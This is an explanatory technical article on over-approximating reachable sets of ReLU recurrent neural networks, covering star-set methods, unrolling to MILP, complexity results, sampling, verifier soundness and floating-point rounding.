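# Over-approximating the reachable sets of recurrent neural networks: tightness and computational cost

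## Recurrent networks and the sets of values they can reach

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Engineers use RNNs to recognise speech, process text, predict the paths of moving vehicles and estimate the remaining life of jet engines. Small, carefully chosen changes to the input can make an RNN give a wrong answer, so anyone who wants to rely on one in a safety-critical system would like to know everything it might do when its inputs vary within given limits. The reachable set is the set of all values that the hidden state or the output can take for inputs within those limits.

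Computing the reachable set exactly soon takes too long. Verifiers, programs that try to prove properties of a network, usually compute an over-approximation instead, which is a set that contains the whole reachable set and possibly more. A closer fit lets the verifier prove more but usually takes longer to compute.

### How a recurrent network computes

Two equations describe a simple RNN. The first updates the hidden state and the second reads an output from it:

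$$h_t = f(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)$$

$$y_t = g(V h_t + c)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input vector at step $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state before the step and $h_t$ is the hidden state after it. The matrix $W$ weights the old hidden state, the matrix $U$ weights the new input, and $b$ is a vector of biases. The activation function $f$ applies to each entry of its input vector separately. The network computes the output $y_t$ from the new hidden state alone, using a matrix $V$, biases $c$ and an activation function $g$. Training sets the weights and biases, and the network uses the same ones at every step. The initial hidden state $h_0$ is usually zero.

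*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the hidden state as a form of memory with no fixed length, which can in principle hold information from the start of the sequence. (The textbook swaps the letters $W$ and $U$.) This memory also makes an RNN hard to analyse, because a change to the first input can still affect the output many steps later.

A neuron's pre-activation is the input to its activation function, which is one entry of $W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b$. The most important activation function here is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Its graph is two straight pieces with a bend at zero.

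A very small network is enough to show most of what follows. It has two ReLU units and takes one number as input at each step. Its hidden state starts at $h_0 = (0, 0)$, every entry of $W$ is 0.5, $U$ is $(1, -1)$ and $b$ is zero. So each unit takes half the sum of the two old hidden values, and then the first unit adds the new input while the second subtracts it. With the inputs 0.6, −0.2 and 0.5, the network goes through these values:

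| Step | Input | Pre-activations | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | (0.6, −0.6) | (0.6, 0) |
| 2 | −0.2 | (0.1, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.5) |
| 3 | 0.5 | (0.8, −0.2) | (0.8, 0) |

If the input −0.2 had come first, the hidden state after it would have been (0, 0.2) instead of (0.1, 0.5). The difference is the lasting effect of the earlier input, 0.6.

Networks in use are larger, and they often stack several recurrent layers, each taking the hidden state of the layer below as its input. The networks that people try to verify are not always much larger, though. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2023) analyses speaker-recognition networks with at most eight units in a recurrent layer, followed by five ordinary layers of 32 ReLU units each.

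### Input sets and the reachable set

The values a network can reach depend on which inputs are allowed. The usual way to define these inputs is to start from a particular input sequence and let every number in it change by at most ε, the perturbation bound. At each step, an input set $X_t$ then replaces the single input vector $x_t$. This set is a box centred on $x_t$, containing every vector whose entries all lie within ε of the corresponding entries of $x_t$. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) uses a slightly more general definition, a ball of radius ε around each input in whatever norm the user picks, which includes the box as one case.

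The horizon, $T$, is the number of steps analyzed. Tran and colleagues used horizons up to 20, with 40 numbers in each input vector and an ε of 0.01, so up to 800 numbers could vary. They asked whether any combination of changes within ε could make the network name a different speaker at the last step.

The reachable set of the hidden state at step $t$, written $H_t$, contains every value of $h_t$ that some choice of inputs from $X_1, \ldots, X_t$ produces. Tran and colleagues compute it from the set one step earlier:

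$$H_t = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((W H_{t-1} + b) \oplus U X_t\big)$$

The symbol ⊕ stands for the Minkowski sum, which adds every point of one set to every point of the other. Adding all the pairs is correct because the input at step $t$ can take any value in its box, whatever happened before. Applying the output equation to every point of $H_t$ gives the reachable set of the output.

If ReLU were linear, the reachable set would be easy to compute, since multiplying a box by a matrix and adding another box gives a convex shape with flat sides. The difficulty comes only from neurons whose inputs can fall on both sides of ReLU's bend at zero. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation has the lower bound $l$ and the upper bound $u$ over the input sets. If $l$ is zero or more, the neuron passes its input through unchanged, and if $u$ is zero or less, it always returns zero, so in both cases it is linear over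 that range. If $l$ is below zero and $u$ is above it, the neuron is unstable, which Lin and Hong call "cross-zero".

Each neuron's label includes its time step as well as its position in the layer, because the same neuron can be stable at step 1 and unstable at step 2. A verifier rarely has the exact range of a pre-activation and uses safe estimates of $l$ and $u$ instead, so a loose estimate can make a neuron count as unstable even when its true range never crosses zero.

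### The exact set at step 1

In the example network, let each input lie anywhere in [−1, 1], which is the input set around 0 with a perturbation bound of 1. At step 1 the previous hidden state contributes nothing, so the pre-activations are $x_1$ and $-x_1$. Both range from −1 to 1, so both neurons are unstable.

If $x_1$ is positive, the first neuron outputs $x_1$ and the second outputs zero, so the hidden state is $(x_1, 0)$. As $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1, this point moves along the horizontal axis from (0, 0) to (1, 0). If $x_1$ is negative, the first neuron outputs zero and the second outputs $-x_1$, so the hidden state $(0, -x_1)$ moves up the vertical axis from (0, 0) to (0, 1) as $x_1$ goes from 0 to −1. The exact reachable set $H_1$ is therefore an L-shape made of two line segments that meet at the origin. If the input set were [0.2, 1] instead, both neurons would be stable, and the reachable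 set would be a single line segment from (0.2, 0) to (1, 0).

The L-shape is not convex. A convex set contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The L-shape contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), because no input makes both units positive at step 1.

The L-shape is a problem because fast verification tools need convex sets. A linear program, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints, can quickly find the largest value of an output over a polytope (a convex shape with flat sides), even in many dimensions, but it cannot search an L-shape in one go. A verifier can keep the two segments as separate pieces and carry both to the next step, where each may bend and split again. Tran and colleagues do this in their exact method, using star sets, a compact way of writing polytopes. A verifier can instead cover the L-shape with one convex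 set, but any such set has to include (0.5, 0.5) and every other point of the triangle between the two segments. A verifier that keeps the pieces can therefore prove that the two units never both exceed 0.4 at step 1, while one that keeps only the triangle cannot.

### Forward and backward

$H_t$ is a forward reachable set, meaning it contains the values the network can reach. The backward reachable set, or preimage, of a region of outcomes contains the starting points that lead to that region.

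In the example network, the first unit reaches 1 or more at step 2 when $|x_1|/2 + x_2$ is at least 1, because the two hidden values add up to $|x_1|$ after step 1. In the square of possible input pairs, this condition holds in two small triangles in the upper corners, one for positive and one for negative $x_1$, which touch at the single point (0, 1). Such sets of inputs normally have several separate pieces. According to the survey *When to Trust AI* (2023), the exact preimage of a target set under a ReLU network is a union of polytopes.

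Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, compute both forward and backward reachable sets for a network whose output becomes its own next input, as when one RNN models a machine and another controls it. The first state in such a loop determines everything that follows, so the "starting points" are the first states. To prove the system safe, one can show either that the forward sets never touch the unsafe region or that the backward sets of the unsafe region never touch the set of initial states. Zhang and Xu generally prefer the forward direction because the set of initial states is usually much smaller than the full range of states over which the backward computation must run.

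The backward set is most useful when the proof fails, because it identifies the initial states responsible. In a simulation of two carts with springs and dampers, Zhang and Xu chose a small unsafe region, computed the states that lead to it over five time steps, and then followed those states forward to get the unsafe sequences. They call the backward analysis of RNNs largely unexplored, and most work on RNNs does use forward analysis.

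When something outside the analyst's control, such as a disturbance, acts at every step, "leads to the region" can mean two things. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes states that *may* reach the target from states that *must*. Suppose the example network is at (1, 0) after step 1. Its first unit may reach 1 or more at the next step, because any input $x_2$ of at least 0.5 will bring it there, but an input of 0 will not. The two units must, however, add up to at least 1, because their pre-activations, $0.5 + x_2$ and $0.5 - x_2$, always add up to 1 and ReLU never lowers a number.

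Backward analysis is used to find the states that may reach a danger or the states that must reach a goal. To be safe, an approximation of the "may" set has to contain the true set, while an approximation of the "must" set has to lie inside it. Backward analysis therefore typically needs both over-approximations and under-approximations, whereas forward analysis can use over-approximations alone.

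### Why sampling does not settle the matter

Running the network on many random input sequences and recording its hidden states gives an estimate of the reachable set with much less computation. Every hidden state found this way lies inside the reachable set, and the method in *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis* (2020) builds on this fact. However, a finite number of runs cannot rule out values that no run reached.

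Random sampling can easily miss such values. In the example network, the first unit can reach 1.5 at step 2. When the two inputs are drawn uniformly at random, only one pair in 200 takes the unit above 1.4, so a sample of 100 pairs has about a 60% chance of including no such pair. This example has only two inputs, while Tran and colleagues had 800.

Akinwande and colleagues point out that sampling remains popular in industry because it scales. It can also be made more rigorous. In *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021) take the smallest convex set around the sampled outputs and pad it with a margin. They prove that, given enough samples, the padded set contains the whole reachable set with high probability, which is sufficient for some purposes. The proof requires a limit on how fast the output can change with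 the input (a Lipschitz constant) and samples that cover the boundary of the input set well enough. On one neural-network verification task, their method was more accurate and much faster than earlier ones.

Where it will not, the verifier has to enclose the reachable set completely, so that the network certainly cannot reach a region outside the enclosure. The enclosure then also includes values that the network can never produce, like (0.5, 0.5) in the example. In an RNN, the enclosure at one step is the starting point for the next, so the excess can compound. How much larger than the true set may an enclosure be, and how much computation does it take to shrink it?

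## Why exact computation becomes too costly

The number of pieces that an exact verifier must track can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The example network has two pieces after step 1, six after step 2 and more than two billion after step 20. Trained networks often produce far fewer pieces, but how many fewer depends heavily on the input sequence.

### Star sets

Tran and colleagues store each piece as a star set, which consists of a centre $c$, basis vectors $v_1, \ldots, v_m$ and linear constraints on the weights of those vectors. The star contains every point of the form

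$$x = c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \cdots + \alpha_m v_m \quad \text{where} \quad C\alpha \le d$$

Here $\alpha$ is the list of weights, and the matrix $C$ and the vector $d$ hold the constraints, including a lower and an upper bound for each weight. Any bounded polytope can be described this way.

One step of an RNN needs three operations on sets, and on stars these require little more than updating the star's representation. In the table, $V$ is the matrix whose columns are the basis vectors.

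| Operation | Centre | Basis vectors | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine map, $x \mapsto Wx + b$ | $Wc + b$ | $Wv_1, \ldots, Wv_m$ | unchanged |
| Intersection with a half-space, $Hx \le g$ | unchanged | unchanged | add $(HV)\alpha \le g - Hc$ |
| Minkowski sum of two stars | sum of the centres | both lists together | both lists together |

The affine map applies the weights and biases, and the Minkowski sum adds the new input. The intersection cuts a star along the flat boundary where a neuron's pre-activation is zero.

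Other ways of writing a polytope make the affine map slow to compute. In *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues analysed feedforward networks, which have no recurrent loop, for aircraft collision avoidance. Their exact star method was more than 70 times faster than an earlier method that used ordinary polyhedra.

In an exact analysis, each weight $\alpha_i$ stands for the change to one input number at one time step. With 40 numbers per input, a star at step 20 has 800 weights. If a star overlaps the unsafe region, its constraints describe exactly which input sequences cause the failure, so an exact analysis can return all the counterexamples instead of a single one.

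### How the stars multiply

The algorithm applies ReLU to one neuron at a time. If the neuron is stable on a star, the algorithm either leaves the star unchanged or sets that neuron's coordinate to zero. If the neuron is unstable, the algorithm splits the star where the pre-activation is zero. It leaves the non-negative part unchanged and uses an affine map to set the coordinate to zero on the negative part.

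In the example network, the input set at step 1 is a star with centre 0 and a single weight $\alpha_1$ between −1 and 1. Multiplying by $U$ gives the pre-activations $\alpha_1(1, -1)$, a diagonal line segment. The split at the first neuron separates $\alpha_1 \ge 0$ from $\alpha_1 < 0$. This also fixes the sign of the second neuron's pre-activation in each half, so the second neuron causes no further split. The two resulting stars are the arms of the L-shape.

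At step 2, the horizontal arm contributes $\alpha_1(0.5, 0.5)$ after multiplication by $W$, and the Minkowski sum adds $\alpha_2(1, -1)$ for the new input. The pre-activations are $\alpha_1/2 + \alpha_2$ and $\alpha_1/2 - \alpha_2$. Both neurons are unstable, but they split the set into three pieces rather than four, because the pre-activations add up to $\alpha_1$, which is nonnegative on this arm, so they cannot both be negative. The vertical arm gives three more pieces. These cover the same regions as the first three, because $W$ uses only the sum of the old hidden values, but the algorithm does not merge duplicates, so it carries all six forward.

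The same argument applies at every later step, so each star splits into three and the number of stars at step $T$ is $2 \cdot 3^{T-1}$. Two neurons therefore produce 39,366 stars at step 10 and about 2.3 billion at step 20.

Checking whether a neuron is unstable also takes time. Finding its exact range on a star requires two linear programs, one for the minimum and one for the maximum. Tran and colleagues avoid many of these with a quick estimate, which sets each weight to whichever end of its range makes the pre-activation smallest or largest and ignores the other constraints. If the estimated range crosses zero but the exact range does not, ruling out the crossing may still require a linear program.

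### The worst case

Suppose an RNN has $n$ hidden units and $p$ outputs, all with ReLU. At step 1 each hidden unit can double the number of stars, so there are at most $2^n$. At step 2 each of those can split into $2^n$ more, for at most $2^{2n}$, and after $T$ steps the limit is $2^{Tn}$. The output layer can double the count another $p$ times. The outputs do not feed back into the hidden state, so their splits do not multiply from step to step, and the worst case at step $T$ is

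$$2^{Tn + p}$$

The number of constraints in each star grows much more slowly than the number of stars. A split adds one constraint to each half, and each new input set adds at most $k$ more. A star in the final output set therefore has at most $T(n + k) + p$ constraints, which is linear in the horizon. For eight hidden units, 20 outputs and a horizon of 20, that is at most 180 constraints plus those on the inputs. A linear-program solver can easily handle a star of that size, but there could be $2^{180}$ of them, or about $10^{54}$.

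Actual counts are usually far lower, since many combinations of active and inactive neurons are impossible, as in the example. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) gives the same $2^n$ bound for a layer of $n$ neurons and cites a parallel algorithm that can find every piece for feedforward networks with thousands of neurons. In an RNN, however, each time step adds $n$ more neurons that may split.

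### What the exact method cost on a small network

To see how far the real count falls below the worst case, Tran and colleagues ran the exact algorithm on a small speaker-recognition network with one hidden layer. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, had trained this network for an earlier comparison and picked 25 random inputs for it. Each input repeats the same numbers at every step, but the perturbations can differ from step to step. Tran and colleagues recorded the number of stars in the output set and the verification time on a desktop computer. Seven of the 25 inputs show the range:

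| Input | Horizon 5 | Horizon 10 | Horizon 15 | Horizon 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3 stars, 0.05 s | 34 stars, 1.21 s | 377 stars, 19.17 s | 4,181 stars, 377.53 s |
| 21 | 2 stars, 0.02 s | 26 stars, 0.39 s | 288 stars, 6.73 s | 3,194 stars, 161.90 s |
| 4 | 2 stars, 0.03 s | 14 stars, 0.24 s | 101 stars, 2.59 s | 784 stars, 32.74 s |
| 10 | 4 stars, 0.03 s | 32 stars, 0.39 s | 128 stars, 1.27 s | 1,024 stars, 22.43 s |
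| 1 | 2 stars, 0.01 s | 4 stars, 0.05 s | 12 stars, 0.17 s | 40 stars, 0.62 s |
| 12 | 2 stars, 0.01 s | 2 stars, 0.02 s | 2 stars, 0.02 s | 2 stars, 0.03 s |
| 3 | 1 star, 0.00 s | 1 star, 0.00 s | 1 star, 0.01 s | 1 star, 0.01 s |

Ten of the 25 inputs had a single star at all four horizons. For these inputs, the network acts as one linear function over the whole input box, and computing the exact reachable set took at most a few hundredths of a second. Five other inputs (4, 10, 21, 22 and 24) accounted for more than 99% of the total time at horizon 20.

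For input 24, the number of stars grew by a factor of about 1.62 per step. The four counts are all Fibonacci numbers, whose successive ratios approach 1.618. This pattern would arise if every split produced one star that splits at the next step and one that splits the step after. In the worst case, the count can double at every step, even for a network with a single hidden unit. Doubling would have multiplied the number of stars by 32,768 between horizons 5 and 20, while the actual factor was about 1,400.

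So the growth is slower than the worst case but still exponential. Computing time grows by a factor of about 1.8 per step, faster than the number of stars, because the average time per star also rose, from 0.017 seconds at horizon 5 to 0.09 seconds at horizon 20. If both trends continued to horizon 40, this one input would need 63 million stars and more than a year of computing.

Exact computation is slow, but it gives a definite answer. At horizon 20, the exact method proved 13 of the inputs robust and found counterexamples for the other 12, which conflicts with the results of RnnVerify, the approximate tool that Jacoby and colleagues built. Some counterexamples were also easy to miss. For input 22 at horizon 15, only one of the 128 stars contained any.

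### The older exact method: unrolling

In *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) convert the RNN into a feedforward network and verify that instead. Their tool, RNSVerify, makes one copy of the recurrent layer for each time step and stacks the copies, so that each takes the hidden state from the previous copy and the input for its own step. They prove that this unrolled network gives the same output as the RNN on every sequence of the chosen length.

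RNSVerify then writes the unrolled network as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, show how to encode one ReLU with pre-activation $a$ and output $y$:

$$y - s = a, \qquad 0 \le y \le M^+(1 - z), \qquad 0 \le s \le M^- z$$

The variable $z$ must be 0 or 1, and the constants satisfy $-M^- \le a \le M^+$. If $z = 0$, then $s$ must be zero, so $y = a$ and the neuron is active. If $z = 1$, then $y$ must be zero, so $a = -s$ and the neuron is inactive. This encoding represents ReLU exactly, but it requires a binary choice for every neuron at every time step. A solver may have to search through exponentially many combinations of these choices, just as the star algorithm may have to keep exponentially many stars.

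Solving time also depends on how the unrolled network carries its inputs. Akintunde and colleagues compared two designs on a network with 16 hidden units that balances a pendulum and reads two numbers at each step. One design multiplies all the inputs by $U$ at the start, so each input takes up 16 numbers in every layer until it is used. The other carries the raw inputs forward and multiplies each one only at the step that uses it, so a waiting input takes up two. At eight steps, the problem had 11,130 variables with early multiplication and 4,970 with late multiplication, and on one query late multiplication cut the solving time from 693 seconds to 0.7.

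However, the late design did not make the cost predictable. On the same query, its solving time rose from 0.004 seconds at one step to 32 seconds at seven, then fell to 0.7 seconds at eight. It probably fell because the property fails at eight steps, and a solver can stop as soon as it finds one counterexample. To prove that the property holds, it must exclude every combination.

On the small speaker-recognition network, Tran and colleagues found their exact star method about ten times faster than RNSVerify on average at horizon 20. The star method averaged 25 seconds per input, so RNSVerify would have averaged around four minutes. The star method is faster because it builds each new set from the previous one instead of forming the large unrolled network. But growth is exponential, and at the rate seen for input 24, about four more time steps would cancel the tenfold speed-up. When Jacoby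 and colleagues tried RNSVerify on this network at horizon 180, it had not finished after 24 hours.

### Why a better algorithm is unlikely to fix this

Deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies one set of linear constraints and produces an output that satisfies another is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. Searching the network's exact reachable set would answer this question, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always produce an exact reachable set small enough to search quickly.

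Katz and colleagues first claimed this result in *Reluplex* (2017). Sälzer and Lange agreed with the claim but found gaps in both halves of the proof. To show that a "yes" is easy to check, Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing an input and running the network on it, but they had not shown that a suitable input can be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which neurons are active, then use a linear program to find a suitable input with a bounded number of digits.

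The other half shows that the problem is hard by translating logical formulas with true-or-false variables into networks. A network's inputs are real numbers, however, and the original proof did not correctly handle values between "true" and "false". Sälzer and Lange repaired this as well, and showed that the problem stays hard with one hidden layer and one output. An RNN that runs for a single step has that shape, so the problem is already hard at horizon 1 if the number of units can grow.

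Their proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the bends in the ReLU neurons. If the number of these neurons is bounded by a constant, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, because the number of on-off patterns to try is also bounded. With no bends, the problem becomes a linear program, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out.

Even narrow networks can be hard to analyse exactly when they run for many steps. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) study ReLU networks with at most four neurons per layer that receive only their own previous output as input after the first step. They ask whether some state in a starting box reaches a target box. Deciding this within $T$ steps is NP-complete if computing time is measured against $T$ itself. If it is measured against the number of digits in $T$, which is far smaller, the problem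 is complete for NEXP, a class that provably contains harder problems than any in NP. With no limit on the steps, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer every case correctly. For networks with one neuron per layer, *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a limited number of steps.

The undecidability follows from *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992), which proved that recurrent networks with rational weights can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and that a single network of about 1,000 units can run any program. A network can therefore be built in which a chosen unit reaches 1 only if a given program eventually stops. A verifier that could always tell whether the unit ever reaches 1 would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. This obstacle disappears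 with a finite horizon, where star sets and unrolling are both complete, given enough time.

These proofs rely on networks built for the purpose. Bournez and colleagues store the simulated machine's memory in the digits of a single number, and reading a symbol multiplies that number by four, which magnifies small differences at every step. They suspect that networks that never magnify differences avoid the NEXP and undecidable cases, and they caution that worst-case results do not by themselves explain how solvers behave on trained networks. The ten inputs that never needed a second star are an example of how easy a trained network can be to analyze.

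For tanh and sigmoid, the smooth activation functions that gated networks use, the exact problem may be harder. Whether any algorithm can decide it depends on unproven mathematical hypotheses. Bournez and colleagues show that if a small tolerance in the answer is allowed, the problem is again NP-complete, even with only six neurons per layer.

Other exact representations can also take exponential time to analyze. The hybrid zonotopes of Zhang and Xu grow only in proportion to the number of unstable neurons, but they use binary variables, so searching them can still take exponential time. A verifier can avoid this by covering both halves of every split with a single star, but the star then includes some unreachable points. Limiting this excess is also hard. Bournez and colleagues prove that in networks whose values lie between 0 and 1, even estimating the worst-case output to within an error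 below 1/4 is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a bound that tight on every network.

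## What a set that is too large can still prove

An over-approximation can prove that a network never does something. The proof has two premises. The enclosure contains every value the network can reach, and it does not touch the unsafe region, which is the set of values that would break the property. It follows that no reachable value is unsafe. With $R$ for the reachable set, $E$ for the enclosure and $B$ for the unsafe region:

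$$R \subseteq E \quad \text{and} \quad E \cap B = \varnothing \quad \Longrightarrow \quad R \cap B = \varnothing$$

A single proof that the verifier's method never leaves out a reachable value establishes the first premise. The verifier then checks the second premise for each property, which takes one linear program if the enclosure is a polytope and the property is a limit on a weighted sum of the outputs.

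The enclosure $E$ can be much larger than the reachable set $R$ and still prove safety, as long as it does not overlap the unsafe region. If it does overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may or may not contain a reachable value.

### Three properties of the L-shape

Suppose that one verifier encloses the L-shape, the example network's exact reachable set after step 1, in the unit square, by bounding each unit separately between 0 and 1. Another uses the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Here are three properties, all of them true:

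| Property at step 1 | Square | Triangle |
|---|---|---|
| The two units never sum to more than 1.5 | not proved | proved |
| The two units are never both at least 0.4 | not proved | not proved |
| The first unit never exceeds 1 | proved | proved |

The largest sum on the triangle is 1, the same as on the L-shape. On the square it is 2, at the corner (1, 1), because separate bounds do not capture the fact that the two units are never large together.

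The second property fails on both enclosures because both contain (0.4, 0.4), and so must any convex set that contains the L-shape. If the threshold were 0.6 instead of 0.4, the triangle would be enough, because two numbers of at least 0.6 sum to at least 1.2. For the third property, even the square works as well as the exact set.

The property that the first unit never exceeds 0.9 is false, because the input 0.95 violates it. Both enclosures overlap the unsafe region, as they do for the true property about 0.4, so a verifier that has only the enclosure cannot distinguish the true property from the false one.

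### Verdicts and counterexamples

Tran and colleagues check whether a network is robust by comparing its output set with an unsafe region. If the two don't overlap, the verdict is ROBUST. If they do, the verdict is NOT ROBUST for an exact set and UNKNOWN for an over-approximation. On their small speaker-recognition network, the approximate method returned UNKNOWN in the cases where the exact method had found the network not robust.

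A verifier is sound if it never claims to have proved a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides whether each property is true or false. Both of Tran and colleagues' methods are sound, but only the exact one is complete. Soundness alone is of little use, since a program that always answers UNKNOWN is sound. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) instead defines a verifier as complete if it confirms every true property, a definition that a program that always answers "true" would also meet.

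In practice, a wrong verdict is much worse than none. Under the scoring rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for UNKNOWN and loses 150 points for an incorrect result. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce an input that causes it.

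An exact analysis can compute that input from the constraints of an unsafe star. For the false property above, the horizontal arm of the L-shape is unsafe where the weight $\alpha_1$ is above 0.9. At step 1 that weight is the input, so the counterexamples are exactly the inputs above 0.9 and up to 1. A point in an over-approximation may not be produced by any input, like (0.5, 0.5) in the triangle. Verifiers that use over-approximations can still find counterexamples by running the network on promising inputs, and many do this before they attempt a proof.

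An over-approximation can disprove a property by itself only when the whole enclosure lies inside the unsafe region. Every reachable value is then unsafe, so any allowed input is a counterexample. For example, the triangle would disprove the claim that the two units always sum to more than 1.5.

### Proofs over 100 steps: RNNs for a cognitive task

In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis* (2020), Zhang, Shinn and colleagues tested how often an over-approximation is enough for a proof about a trained network. They used a task that neuroscientists give to people and animals. Dots on a screen move in random directions but drift on average to the left or right, and the subject reports the drift by looking left or right. Neuroscientists also train RNNs on this task to study how decisions form. One open question is whether the decision builds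 up from all the evidence or can be triggered by a single moment of strong evidence.

The network has seven hidden units with ReLU and runs for 110 steps: 10 before the dots appear, 50 while they move and 50 for the response. One input carries the noisy evidence about direction, and the other switches from 0 to 1 when the response phase starts. A run counts as a choice if the last ten outputs are all at least 0.5 or all at most −0.5. The inputs in the first 10 steps are constant, so a verifier can compute those steps in advance. The remaining 100 steps could split the reachable set into up to $2^{700}$ pieces.

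The first property was that the network chooses correctly whenever the evidence stays within a given range, all positive or all negative, while the dots move. Zhang and colleagues tested 30 ranges, centred on values from ±0.001 to ±1.024. The widest ran from about 0.6 to 1.6 times the centre. They gave each method 100 minutes per range and compared three of their own:

- **Propagation** carries exact polytopes forward. For each polytope it first computes a quick box around all the outputs that could follow, and if the box is safe it drops the polytope.
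- **Refinement** adds approximation once there are too many polytopes, with the threshold set at 50. From then on it covers pieces that came from the same polytope with a single convex set. If a final set is partly unsafe, it returns to the exact pieces behind that set, carries them further exactly and approximates again later. This must end, because the number of exact pieces is finite.
- **Invariants** are polytopes that the hidden state cannot leave during a phase. The method takes a reachable polytope, computes where it goes in one step and pushes its faces outward to include the result. It repeats this until nothing escapes, which covers all the remaining steps of the phase at once. If the polytope grows into the unsafe region first, the method takes an exact step and tries again.

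They also ran NNV, a tool that uses star sets, in an exact mode and in an approximate mode that replaces many stars with a box. The table shows how many ranges each method settled. "Simple" ranges are those that boxes alone can settle.

| Ranges | Propagation | Refinement | Invariants | NNV exact | NNV approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (19) | 19 | 19 | 19 | 16 | 19 |
| Harder, positive evidence (8) | 4 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
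| Harder, negative evidence (3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The property turned out to be false for three of the 30 ranges, those around 0.001, where the positive evidence is weakest.

The crudest enclosure was enough for 19 ranges, and Zhang and colleagues' methods took 0.2 seconds on average. NNV's exact mode ran out of time on three of these ranges. On the eight harder positive ranges, the number of polytopes grew sharply, and approximation raised the number of ranges settled from four to seven or eight. Zhang and colleagues conclude that approximate regions are "often sufficient", so only a few refinements are needed. The type of approximation still matters, because NNV's boxes were too coarse for five of the eight harder ranges.

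Zhang and colleagues' methods failed on negative evidence for a different reason. They have to list every face of a polytope, and the polytopes gained about 100,000 faces within the first 15 steps. NNV uses star sets, which do not require listing faces, and needed only half a second.

The second property, that one contrary piece of evidence at one of the first four moments of the stimulus cannot overturn the rest, was harder to verify. Zhang and colleagues tried only two methods on its 48 cases. Invariants settled 23, in 804 seconds each on average, and NNV's exact mode settled 29, in about 30 seconds each. The contrary evidence disturbs the hidden state, and the numbers of polytopes and faces both grow. The researchers had also trained this very small network to be easy to verify, so more cases may well remain unsettled for larger RNNs.

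### Is heavy testing enough?

Even after a network has passed millions of tests, a proof can rule out failures that the tests missed. Random sampling can easily miss rare values. An adversarial attack searches more directly, using the network's gradients to move an input step by step towards a wrong answer while keeping it within the perturbation bound. But as Szász and colleagues point out, a search that answers "true" whenever it finds no failure is not sound.

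Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) showed in *SoundnessBench* how much such a search can miss. They trained 26 small networks to fail on particular inputs and resist attacks everywhere else. They then attacked the networks from 1,000 random starts, with 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, which combines several strategies. The attacks missed 206 of the planted failures.

None of these networks was recurrent, and all were trained to hide their failures. In the two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely, the failures were on average less than 0.001 away from correctly classified inputs. So the experiment shows that heavy testing can miss failures, but not how common hidden failures are in ordinary networks. They can occur in an RNN that nobody trained to hide them, such as the speaker-recognition network with counterexamples in only one of its 128 stars. A failure that rare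 may be acceptable if the perturbations are random noise, but it matters much more if an attacker can choose the input.

Testing is still useful, partly because verifiers can be wrong, as RnnVerify was on some of the speaker-recognition inputs. A proof that a method is sound does not rule out mistakes in the code. Three of the verifiers Zhou and colleagues tested reported some of the planted failures as safe. Two of the three shared a library that mishandled one type of layer, and its developers then fixed the bug. At VNN-COMP 2026, Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one and solved 3,164 instances in the main track.

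### Rounding in the program that runs

Most verifiers model the network as computing with real numbers, but the program that runs it uses floating-point numbers and rounds after almost every operation. An enclosure could therefore contain every value of the modeled network and still miss one that the program produces.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that rounding can make the activation function SoftSign, $x/(1+|x|)$, decrease as $x$ grows, which it never does in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, it returns 0.9375 for 15 and about 0.93749994 for 15.000003. The order of operations can also change the result. In 64-bit arithmetic, working from left to right, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0 and $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. Different hardware and software add numbers in different orders, so the same network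 can give different outputs on different machines.

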